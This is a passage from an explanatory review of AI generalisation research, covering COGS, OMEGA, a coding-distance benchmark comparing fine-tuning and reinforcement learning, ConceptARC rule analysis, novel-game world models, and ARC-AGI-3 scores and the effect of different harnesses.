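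Jabbar and colleagues argue that the second test is unfair. Many other names appear as both subjects and objects in the training data, so the network only has to infer that "Paula" is a name too. But the data contain no evidence that "beside the table" can follow a subject, and a learner could reasonably conclude that it can't. English does have such restrictions, since speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". When Jabbar and colleagues added subjects with "beside" phrases to the training data of a revised COGS, accuracy on the second test rose from 4% to 87%.

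Kim and Smolensky (2024) defended the test by teaching people an artificial language with a similar gap, which people filled more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already have years of experience with language. A language model that had already learned from ordinary text got 76% right on the second test, while a network without that experience got 0%. So failure on items far from the training examples may mean only that those examples gave no reason to expect the intended answer.

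### Larger, combined and rethought problems

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) test three ways of going beyond the training examples in mathematics. They wrote roughly 40 problem-generating templates, each meant to exercise a single strategy. The table gives an example of each test.

| Test | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Count them in a twelve-sided figure |
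| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can form | Count the n-letter words that n − 1 each of c, a and b can form |

The exploratory problem needs the same method on a larger scale. In the compositional problem, the solver has to factorise the polynomials into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), then identify the common factor x² + 1, as one would with two whole numbers.

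For the transformative problem, the method from training counts the words separately for each possible number of c's, which is unmanageable when n can be any number. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ words of n letters and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

The problem about the twelve-sided figure also appears in one of the compositional tests, for a model trained on rotating polygons and counting patterns of letters. Whether the problem tests exploration or composition therefore depends on the model's training data. Transfer distance also depends on the training data, so it can't be determined from the test item alone.

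In each experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 fairly easy problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely.

The gains were largest on the exploratory tests. Accuracy on a family of logic puzzles rose from 30% to 91% at the difficulty used in training, and reached 83% one level higher. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the training difficulty and 8 points on harder problems. Training on harder problems did not always extend the range of difficulty a model could handle. For highest common factors of very long numbers, accuracy at the fifth level was 3% whether training stopped at the second level or the fourth.

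On the compositional tests, the model got much better at some of the separate skills (for example, from 13% to 69% on rotated polygons) but typically gained less than 6 points on problems that combined two of them. The largest gain was from 5% to 20%, which is only three to eight more problems solved, because each test had 20 to 50 problems. This gain depended on which skills the model had practised. When Sun and colleagues trained it on two unrelated skills instead, accuracy on the same test fell slightly, from 5% to 2%.

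Training barely improved accuracy on the transformative tests, where it was often zero, and in one case made it worse. In that case, the model practised finding the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows, on small matrices of ordinary numbers. Its accuracy on those rose by 56 points. The test used checkerboards of ones and zeros, which have rank 2 at any size above one by one because they contain only two different rows. Accuracy on these fell from 70% before training to 40% after.

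Sun and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit at the expense of alternatives. They may be right, but the practised method, which subtracts rows from one another until only independent ones remain, also works on a checkerboard, so it is unclear whether sticking to it caused the failures. They give no margins of error, citing the cost of training, and with so few problems, the 30-point drop could be considerably smaller or larger in a second run.

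Jabbar and colleagues' objection also applies to the transformative tests. The 1,000 problems about counting case by case give no hint of the trick of counting everything and subtracting, so if the model didn't already know the trick from earlier training, it had little chance of learning it from these problems.

### One programming problem at five distances

The three tests in OMEGA differ in kind and have no common scale. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to build one by starting from a single training example (the seed) and removing the features a test item shares with it, one at a time. They use 64 competition problems from Codeforces as seeds.

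In one seed, a girl has to cross a maze that is two cells high and up to 100,000 cells long. She can move only between cells that share a side. Cells turn to lava and back, one at a time, and after each change the program must report whether she can get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The table shows how the test items made from this seed become progressively less similar to it.

| Level | What the item shares with the seed | Example |
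|---|---|---|
| D0 | Everything | The maze, with a program in Python |
| D1 | Everything except the programming language | The maze, with a program in C++ |
| D2 | The rules, input format and test cases, but not the story | A trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen |
| D3 | Only the broad family of algorithm | The smallest number of buses needed to get from one city to another |
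| D4 | Nothing by design | Whether a network with one extra link has a path of an exact length |

For D2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to solve each new problem without seeing the original, using a program that passed the original test cases. The researchers also checked a tenth of the stories by hand. For D3, a matching algorithm paired each seed with a different problem from the same family, such as graphs or data structures.

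The model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that it found difficult but could solve at least once in eight attempts. They score it by its pass rate, the share of attempts in which its program passes every test case. If rᵢ is the pass rate at level i, then

gain(i) = rᵢ after learning − rᵢ before learning

normalised gain(i) = gain(i) / (1 − rᵢ before learning)

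The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. At D1, for example, the pass rate was 0.24 before learning and 0.44 after one kind of training. The gain is 0.20 out of a possible 0.76, so the normalised gain is about 26%.

Normalised gain works less well for losses. A fall from 22% to 10% gives a normalised gain of −0.12/0.78, or about −15%, which sounds mild even though the model has lost more than half of its successes. A loss is easier to understand as a share of the original pass rate.

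### Comparing methods at equal success on the seeds

Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of learning from the same 64 seeds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a reference solution, including the reasoning that leads to the program. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own programs and rewards it only when a program passes all the tests. In-context learning leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts one seed with its solution in the prompt.

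A method that runs for longer will usually do better on the seeds and on items close to them. If one method reaches 80% on the seeds and another reaches 50%, a higher C++ score for the first doesn't show that its learning extends further. Zhang and colleagues therefore save the model repeatedly during training and compare versions with about the same pass rate at D0, which they call a matched-memorisation comparison. The table shows results at a D0 of about 70%, except for in-context learning, which has only one D0 level.

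| Method | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 69% | 44% | 29% | 18% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 71% | 40% | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71% | 63% | 43% | 32% | 34% |
| In-context learning, matching seed in the prompt | 65% | 57% | 63% | 17% | 10% |

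Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on reference solutions at every distance, by 63% to 44% in C++ and by 43% to 29% with a new story. The fine-tuned model solved most of the seeds but did no better than the original model once the story changed.

Earlier in training, when success on the seeds (D0) was about 40%, the fine-tuned model had the higher pass rate in C++, at 41% compared with 34% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. As D0 rose to about 70%, the fine-tuned model's C++ pass rate rose only to 44%, while the other model's rose to 63%. Fine-tuning gave the model some ability that carried over to C++ early on, but after that the model mostly learned the Python solutions.

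Zhang and colleagues say fine-tuning falls behind partly because the model loses skill in C++. On average, 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's C++ programs did not compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. But compile errors can't be the main reason, because the model that learned from its own correct solutions had a compile error rate of only 6.8% and still did slightly worse in C++ than the model that learned from reference solutions.

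### The drop in in-context learning

In-context learning held up well from D0 to D2, then fell from 63% to 17%, below the 24% the model scored with no example. Zhang and colleagues call this a correspondence bottleneck, meaning that the method works only when the example and the new problem have the same solution.

The high score at D2 is less impressive than it looks, because the D2 problems keep the seed's input format and test cases. The model could pass by copying the Python program in the prompt unchanged, so it only has to recognise that the trolley problem is the same as the maze problem. Its failure rate of about a third at D0 is more surprising, because there the prompt contained a solution to the same problem. When the prompt gave only the program and a note that the two problems were identical, the pass rate was still just 68%.

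Part of the fall at D3 occurs because an unsuitable example harms performance. Including a randomly chosen seed in the prompt lowered the pass rate from 26% to 21% even at D0, and from 22% to 10% at D4. The effect was milder in competition mathematics, where worked solutions that no longer applied misled models on some problems.

These experiments supply the right seed, but in practice someone has to find it. Zhang and colleagues tested several automatic ways of choosing among the 64 seeds. A search for similar wording found the right seed for every D0 problem but for only 47.5% of the retold ones, and the pass rate at D2 fell to 44%. A language model that read all 64 problems in full found the right seed every time, and the pass rate returned to 64%. Gentner's film study found that people have the same weakness as the wording search.

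At D3, the researchers paired the problem with a seed that shares only a broad label with it, such as "mathematics" or "data structures". No search method found that seed, but this is hardly a failure, because another seed may well have been more useful.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

In 2025, Chu and colleagues summarised the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". The results at D1 and D2 seem to support this. At D3 and D4, however, the model fine-tuned on its own correct solutions did about as well as the one trained by RL, and both beat the original model. Only fine-tuning on solutions from people or other models lowered performance there. The effect of fine-tuning evidently depends partly on whose solutions the model imitates.

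Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each set of solutions was to the model before training, using perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity was 1.30 for the model's own solutions, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for solutions from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Performance at the far levels was worse with less predictable solutions, and the GPT-OSS solutions reduced performance the most.

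Other studies have found similar results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while fine-tuning strengthens only those in the demonstrations. In its experiments, fine-tuning on demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the fine-tuned Qwen model outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning.

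*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that fine-tuning extends to unfamiliar problems as long as the training data cover the methods they need well enough. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that the length of training and the ability of the original model also matter. It repeated an experiment in which fine-tuning on mathematics had hardly helped in other fields, and found a different outcome after longer training. The claim that RL generalises while SFT memorises therefore describes some training sets better than others.

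The ranking of methods can also reverse as distance increases. Zhang and colleagues tested self-distillation, which trains the model to behave without the example as it would with the example in its prompt. With D0 performance at about 60%, self-distillation did better than fine-tuning on reference solutions at D1 (51% against 41%) and D2 (40% against 31%), but worse at D3 (13% against 19%) and D4 (16% against 22%). Hints about the key idea let reinforcement learning reach the same D0 performance in 60 steps instead of 170. Results with hints were similar to those without them at D1 and D2, but lower further away. A developer who tested only close variants would have preferred self-distillation and hints.

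### How much of the gain comes from the seed?

The term "matched memorisation" is accurate only if success at D0 measures memory. That is a reasonable assumption for fine-tuning, which shows the model a solution to each seed. Reinforcement learning never shows the model a solution, so a model trained this way can raise its D0 score by becoming a better programmer. Two models that score 70% at D0 may therefore have memorised very different amounts.

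The results at D4 suggest that this happened. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 12 points on unrelated problems, which have no seed to transfer from, and by 14 points on retold seeds. If we treat the 12 points as general improvement, only about 2 points are left for what the model learned from the particular seed. Fine-tuning also leaves about 2 points, since its pass rate did not change at D2 and fell by 2 points at D4. By this estimate, the advantage of reinforcement learning on retold problems comes almost entirely from better programming in general. In C++, the same subtraction leaves much more, about 26 points for reinforcement learning and 22 for fine-tuning.

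This calculation is rough because the D2 and D4 problems differ, and a general improvement may not help equally with both. A cleaner control would be to train the model on half of the seeds and test it on retold versions of all 64. The difference in performance between the two halves would show how much the model gained from training on specific seeds.

The sample is also small. The eight attempts at each problem are related, like variants of one arithmetic template, so a pass rate of 43% on 64 problems could have a margin of error as large as 12 points. The real margin is probably smaller, and testing all the methods on the same problems makes comparisons more reliable, but differences of two or three points still mean little. Zhang and colleagues' tables list the original model's score at D4 as 22% in one place and 19% in another. A fine-tuned model with the same learning rate and number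 of steps scores 32% at D2 in one table and 14% in another, perhaps because one table is based on an earlier version of the retold problems.

Most of the results come from one 4-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, and reinforcement learning was again ahead, though by less. With D0 at about 50%, reinforcement learning scored 13% in C++ against 6% for fine-tuning, and 25% against 20% on retold problems. When they repeated the main comparison with 256 seeds, reinforcement learning kept its lead at D1 and, less clearly, at D2, but the methods scored about the same at D3 and D4. The finding that reinforcement learning preserves performance far from the seeds is therefore less secure than the finding about C++.

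The far problems are also harder. The average Codeforces rating, which is higher for harder problems, rises from 1,706 for the seeds to 1,905 at D3 and 2,076 at D4. This matters less because every level passed the same filter, the original model's pass rates were similar at every level (22% to 29%), and the test measures gains instead of raw scores. But problems that need more steps may still be harder to improve on, even if the model can already solve them occasionally by luck.

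### Is the number of shared features a distance?

Counting shared features ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distance between them. Changing the language removes one shared feature, while the step from D2 to D3 removes the algorithm, the input format and the tests together. As expected, in-context learning collapses at that step. One could add problems between D2 and D3 that need the same algorithm with a different output, or most of the algorithm with one step changed.

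The gap between D3 and D4 is probably too narrow. Reinforcement learning gained 8 points on problems from the same family as the seed (D3) and 12 on unrelated ones (D4), although the order predicts a smaller gain on D4. Sharing a family with the seed seems to help little or not at all, at least when the families are this broad. Zhang and colleagues validate the order by showing that the problems' wording grows less similar to the seed's at each step, but the similarity scores for D3 and D4 are almost the same (0.373 and 0.346), and they measure only the text.

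The levels also don't seem to remove shared features one at a time. By definition, a D2 problem shares neither its programming language nor its story with the seed. Yet in their hint for D2, Zhang and colleagues tell the model that only the description differs, and the untrained Llama model solved 2% of the problems at D1 and 16% at D2. The D2 programs were apparently in Python. If so, D1 and D2 change the seed in different ways, and neither is clearly further from it. The new language was harder for the Llama model, while the new story was harder for the fine-tuned Qwen model.

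A tester who tried every combination of features would not need a single order. With two languages and two stories, each seed would have four versions, and the tester could see whether the effects of changing the language and changing the story add up. This would give a profile for each kind of change, as in the robot tests, instead of one curve.

In terms of the pen problem, D1 and D2 change the seed's surface but keep its structure and solution, while D3 and D4 change both surface and structure, making it a different problem. No level keeps the surface and changes the structure, so a model that repeats the seed's solution whenever it recognises the seed will do well through D2.

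A small edit to the maze would catch it. In the original, two lava cells in different rows block the way if they are directly opposite or diagonally adjacent. If the girl may also move diagonally, only directly opposite lava cells block her. The story, input format and nearly all of the text stay the same, but the old program reports some open mazes as closed.

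## Puzzles and games whose rules must be discovered

In some puzzles and games, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples, or by trying things and watching what happens. In a programming problem, by contrast, the solver is told exactly what to do. Letter-string puzzles also have hidden rules, but these come from a small set. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the best-known collection of hidden-rule puzzles, each puzzle is meant to have its own rule.

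### A few coloured grids

François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper that defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with each cell in one of ten colours. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a test grid and get every cell right.

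In one small puzzle of this kind, the first input grid is black except for a hollow green rectangle and three red cells, one inside the rectangle and two outside. In the output grid, the only change is that the inside cell is yellow. In the second pair, the rectangle is blue and in a different corner, with two red cells inside and one outside, and both inside cells turn yellow. This pair rules out the idea that only one cell ever changes, and shows that the rectangle's colour and position don't matter. The test grid has a large grey rectangle with three red cells inside and four outside, and the solver should turn the three inside cells yellow.

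To find this rule, a solver must treat the rectangle as a single object and know what "inside" means. Chollet limited ARC to basic concepts like these, including objects, number and simple geometry. Psychologists call them core knowledge and think people have them from early in life. In ARC, they serve as the past experience that all solvers share. Under the earlier definition of an analogy, the example pairs are the source and the test grid is the target, but the solver must work out the relations R alone.

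An ARC task may combine several concepts, so a failure doesn't show which one the solver lacks. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) also suggested in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that ARC may have been too hard to be useful for research. Their easier collection, ConceptARC, has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each task has three test grids, for a total of 480.

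### Right grids and intended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave these 480 items to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. For comparison, the team used unpublished answers from the people in the original ConceptARC study, who saw images.

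The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the task was designed around. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The table shows results for models that could also write and run Python programs. In the text rows, the last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Solver | Grid right | Intended rule, when the grid was right | Intended rule, all items |
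|---|---|---|---|
| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | not recorded |
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |

On puzzles presented as text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but for more than a quarter of the grids it got right, it stated an unintended or incorrect rule. Accuracy also exaggerates the difference between models. o3's accuracy on the text grids was about 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, yet the two stated the intended rule equally often. Part of this gap arose because the scoring counted Claude's answers as incorrect when they were in the wrong format.

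A solver can get the right grid with an unintended rule, as in this made-up example. Each input is a row of three cells and the output is one cell. Red, green, grey becomes green, and blue, yellow, cyan becomes yellow. Most people would say the rule is to keep the middle colour. But ARC represents colours as digits, so these examples are also 2 3 5 becoming 3 and 1 4 8 becoming 4, and the rule could be to keep the second-smallest number. If the test row is 2 6 7, both rules give 6, so the answer doesn't show which one the solver used. If it is 7 2 6, the intended rule gives 2 and the other gives 6.

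Claude used almost this rule on a real ConceptARC task about the middle colour. It picked out the rarest values, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right. In a task about overlapping shapes, it took the bottom shape to be the one whose colour filled the smallest share of the box around it. That rule would also have worked on the task's other test grids. More items of the same kind would not have exposed the rule, but a variant with a densely filled shape at the bottom would have.

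The human figure of 91.1% may be too high, because it excludes the 18.8% of people's correct grids for which the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those grids came from the intended rule, the figure would be 74.0%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini and below Claude's. That is an extreme assumption, but the true difference could well be smaller than 91% against 73%. People also never saw the digits, so they could not use number shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might use such shortcuts too.

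A stated rule also does not prove how a model found its answer, even when it matches the grid, as it did in more than 90% of the cases the team examined. When the team ran each model three times on 48 of the items, the rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of them. The classes therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to a particular task.

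### Right rules and wrong grids

With images, the models often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% of items but the right grid for only 5.8%. When it gave the intended rule, its grid was wrong about four-fifths of the time. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. These visual errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. With Python, o3's accuracy on images rose from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid.

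Drawing the answer can also be a problem with text. On counting tasks, which usually need a very small output, o3 got 80% right and people got 61%. On tasks about cleaning up stray cells, which require reproducing nearly the whole grid, o3 got 47% right and people got 89%. As in the dispute about counting in letter strings, a solver can understand a puzzle and still fail on an extra skill that the test requires.

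### Changing the digits, adding test grids

Beger and colleagues also tested whether models relied on ARC's particular digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1, and gave the public tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Over two runs, accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the original ARC, and from 22–23% to 13–17% on its harder successor. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits, meaning it had adapted too closely to them in training.

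Replacing the digits with symbols is like a random perturbation, except that the symbols weren't chosen at random, and it revealed a weakness that ordinary scores had hidden. But symbols may be harder for a language model to process than digits for reasons unrelated to ARC. A better control would keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for. The format would stay familiar, but shortcuts based on the order of the numbers would stop working. With symbols, GPT-5.2 still kept about four-fifths of its accuracy on the original tasks, so familiarity with the digits explains only part of its score.

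When a task has only one test grid, a model can get it right by luck. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates ConceptARC-style tasks by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They made 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate of the open models they tested, getting 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of tasks.

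If a model solved either all of a rule's grids or none of them, the two figures would be the same. If its errors were independent, the second would be 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%. The actual result lies between these, so the models evidently used many rules that worked on some grids and failed on others, or applied good rules unreliably, and the strict measure can't show which.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that models' internal representations of the tasks clustered mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, and much less by concepts like "inside and outside". Even when a model solves an analogy task, it may therefore not group tasks by the relations the designer chose.

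### New parameters and new rules

A grid puzzle presents all its evidence at once, whereas an unfamiliar game also requires the player to decide what to try. For this reason, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose testing AI systems with games in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. Chollet is one of the paper's many authors.

They argue that most tests of generalisation in games keep the rules and goals the same and change only parameters, such as the starting position, the appearance of the screen or the layout of a level. They call a game novel if it has rules, object properties or goals that the player doesn't know and must infer through play. For example, suppose arrow keys move a token one cell at a time through a maze. Moving the walls changes only a parameter. If the token now slides until it hits a wall, the game has a new rule, and a player who plans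 routes the old way will keep overshooting.

Ying and colleagues describe this kind of learning as the revision of a world model, an internal picture of how an environment works. In a simplified version of their formula,

P(Ω₁ | e, Ω₂) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂)

where Ω₁ is a possible model of this game, Ω₂ is the player's general knowledge and e is what the player has observed. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When the token first slides four cells, the one-cell model gives that observation a probability of practically zero, so the player drops it. General knowledge about objects makes "it slides until something stops it" more plausible than "it always moves four cells". One more key press, with the wall at a different distance, would settle the matter, and a good player will choose that press deliberately.

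They want the games to be easy for people to learn and varied in what they require, including games with other players whose intentions matter. They also want a process that keeps producing new games, because a game stops being novel once systems have practised it. They suggest measuring success within a limited number of attempts, the number of plays needed to reach average human performance, and the pattern of exploration. One test, AutumnBench, lets the agent explore without any goal and then tests how well it can predict hidden frames, spot events that break the rules, and plan. This measures knowledge of the rules separately from winning, much as stated rules do for grid puzzles.

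The distinction between rules and parameters is less clear than the proposal requires. A programmer could write both maze games as one program with a setting for how far the token moves, and then sliding would be only a new parameter. Ying and colleagues also ask for games significantly distinct from well-known ones, yet suggest altering popular games as a promising way to produce them. But an altered popular game is close to a counterfactual task, which tests whether a player can drop an old rule, a somewhat different skill from discovering an unfamiliar one.

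### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third benchmark in a series from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run competitions based on ARC, and how its designers check that its games differ. They ask whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too alike. Of the earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 is the original ARC under a new name, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has grid puzzles that need more steps.

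ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The player is not told the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models and half for competitions. The private games are harder and are deliberately different from the public ones.

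The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Using fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

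Suppose that an AI matches the human number on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

although it completed three of the five levels. An AI that only finishes the first level, with three times the human number of actions, scores (1/9)/15, or about 0.7%. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do nothing in these games.

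The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The number h is roughly the median among those who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI used the published records of play to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Scores since 2020

The table shows how quickly scores have risen on the three benchmarks. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from the private games used to test commercial models.

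| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Competition winner | about 54% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | late 2024 | Preview of o3, high effort | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Leading models | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's published table | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
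| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

OpenAI reported the 95.0% itself on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize measured the last two scores and published them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The competition winners ran under strict limits on computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. The top system in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, which used different games, was a small image-processing network that learned by trial and error. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), far more than any leading language model scored at the full release.

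Such gains have three main explanations. The models may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, they may have trained on similar puzzles and games, or the software around them may be handling more of the task.

### Help from the harness

A harness is the program that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize measured scores for Astra of 96.7% to 99.9% at all six settings of reasoning effort with the provider's harness, and 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one.

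OpenAI had described the problem about five weeks before Astra's launch, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

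The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all alike. The provider's harness seems better for comparing a model with people, because human testers also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. This memory is a general feature of OpenAI's products and gives the model no advice about the games. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the two harnesses suggests that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on heavy prompt optimisation, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from researchers that its record scores do.

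Most of the progress from Sol to Astra remains when both models are tested with the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

One harness built specially for these games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that such harnesses help only on games their builders have seen. However, neither game is among the three that the foundation says it showed to the builders, so the example mainly shows that the help is uneven. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. Self-reported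 scores on public games mean little. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

The format of the games may also matter. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes versions of five public games that replace the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games at release, cleared every level of all five. On these versions, people also lacked the efficiency advantage they have on the original games. The text games could not copy the spatial logic exactly, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the result suggests that the model's low official score came partly from trouble with visual layouts, not only from an inability to discover rules.

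### Training on similar tasks

The foundation itself believes that training on similar tasks has inflated scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that few private test puzzles would be really new to the model, even if none had leaked.

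The published evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. These are the correct colours for ARC, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how many puzzles it had been trained on or how much that training raised its score. The test with symbols suggests that familiarity with the digits raised GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC by roughly 14 points. However, changing the symbols would not have removed any advantage from familiarity with common types of rule.

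For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games unlike the public ones and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official ranking. But it can't inspect a company's training data, and developers had about five months between the March release and Astra's results to generate similar games for training. The private games would protect against this only if their rules also fall outside the range of the generated ones, which outsiders can't check.

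A tester could look for signs of such practice by changing one rule in each of several games that a model has already solved, then comparing how the model and people who know the original games explore the altered versions. A model that relies on a stock of familiar game types should keep playing by the old rule for longer than those people do. The changes would need to be ones that people notice quickly, because otherwise the altered games might just be harder.

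### How far does Astra's result generalise?

The best evidence for wider generalisation is how few actions Astra needs. With the provider's harness, at its highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. A system that succeeded by brute force would need many more. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

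Astra's notes suggest the same. For each game, Astra invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. In a separate test where it could run its own code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then added combat rules and moving guards as it met them. This looks like building and revising a world model, which Ying and colleagues want to measure, though Astra could have learned to take such notes from practice on similar games.

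The evidence makes it hard to attribute Astra's score to the harness or to memorised games alone, but how much of it comes from practice on similar games is still unknown. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. Ying and colleagues' proposal includes games whose rules change during play and games that depend on understanding other players, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence that a system can play either kind well.

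## Easy-to-check shifts as stand-ins for those that cannot be checked

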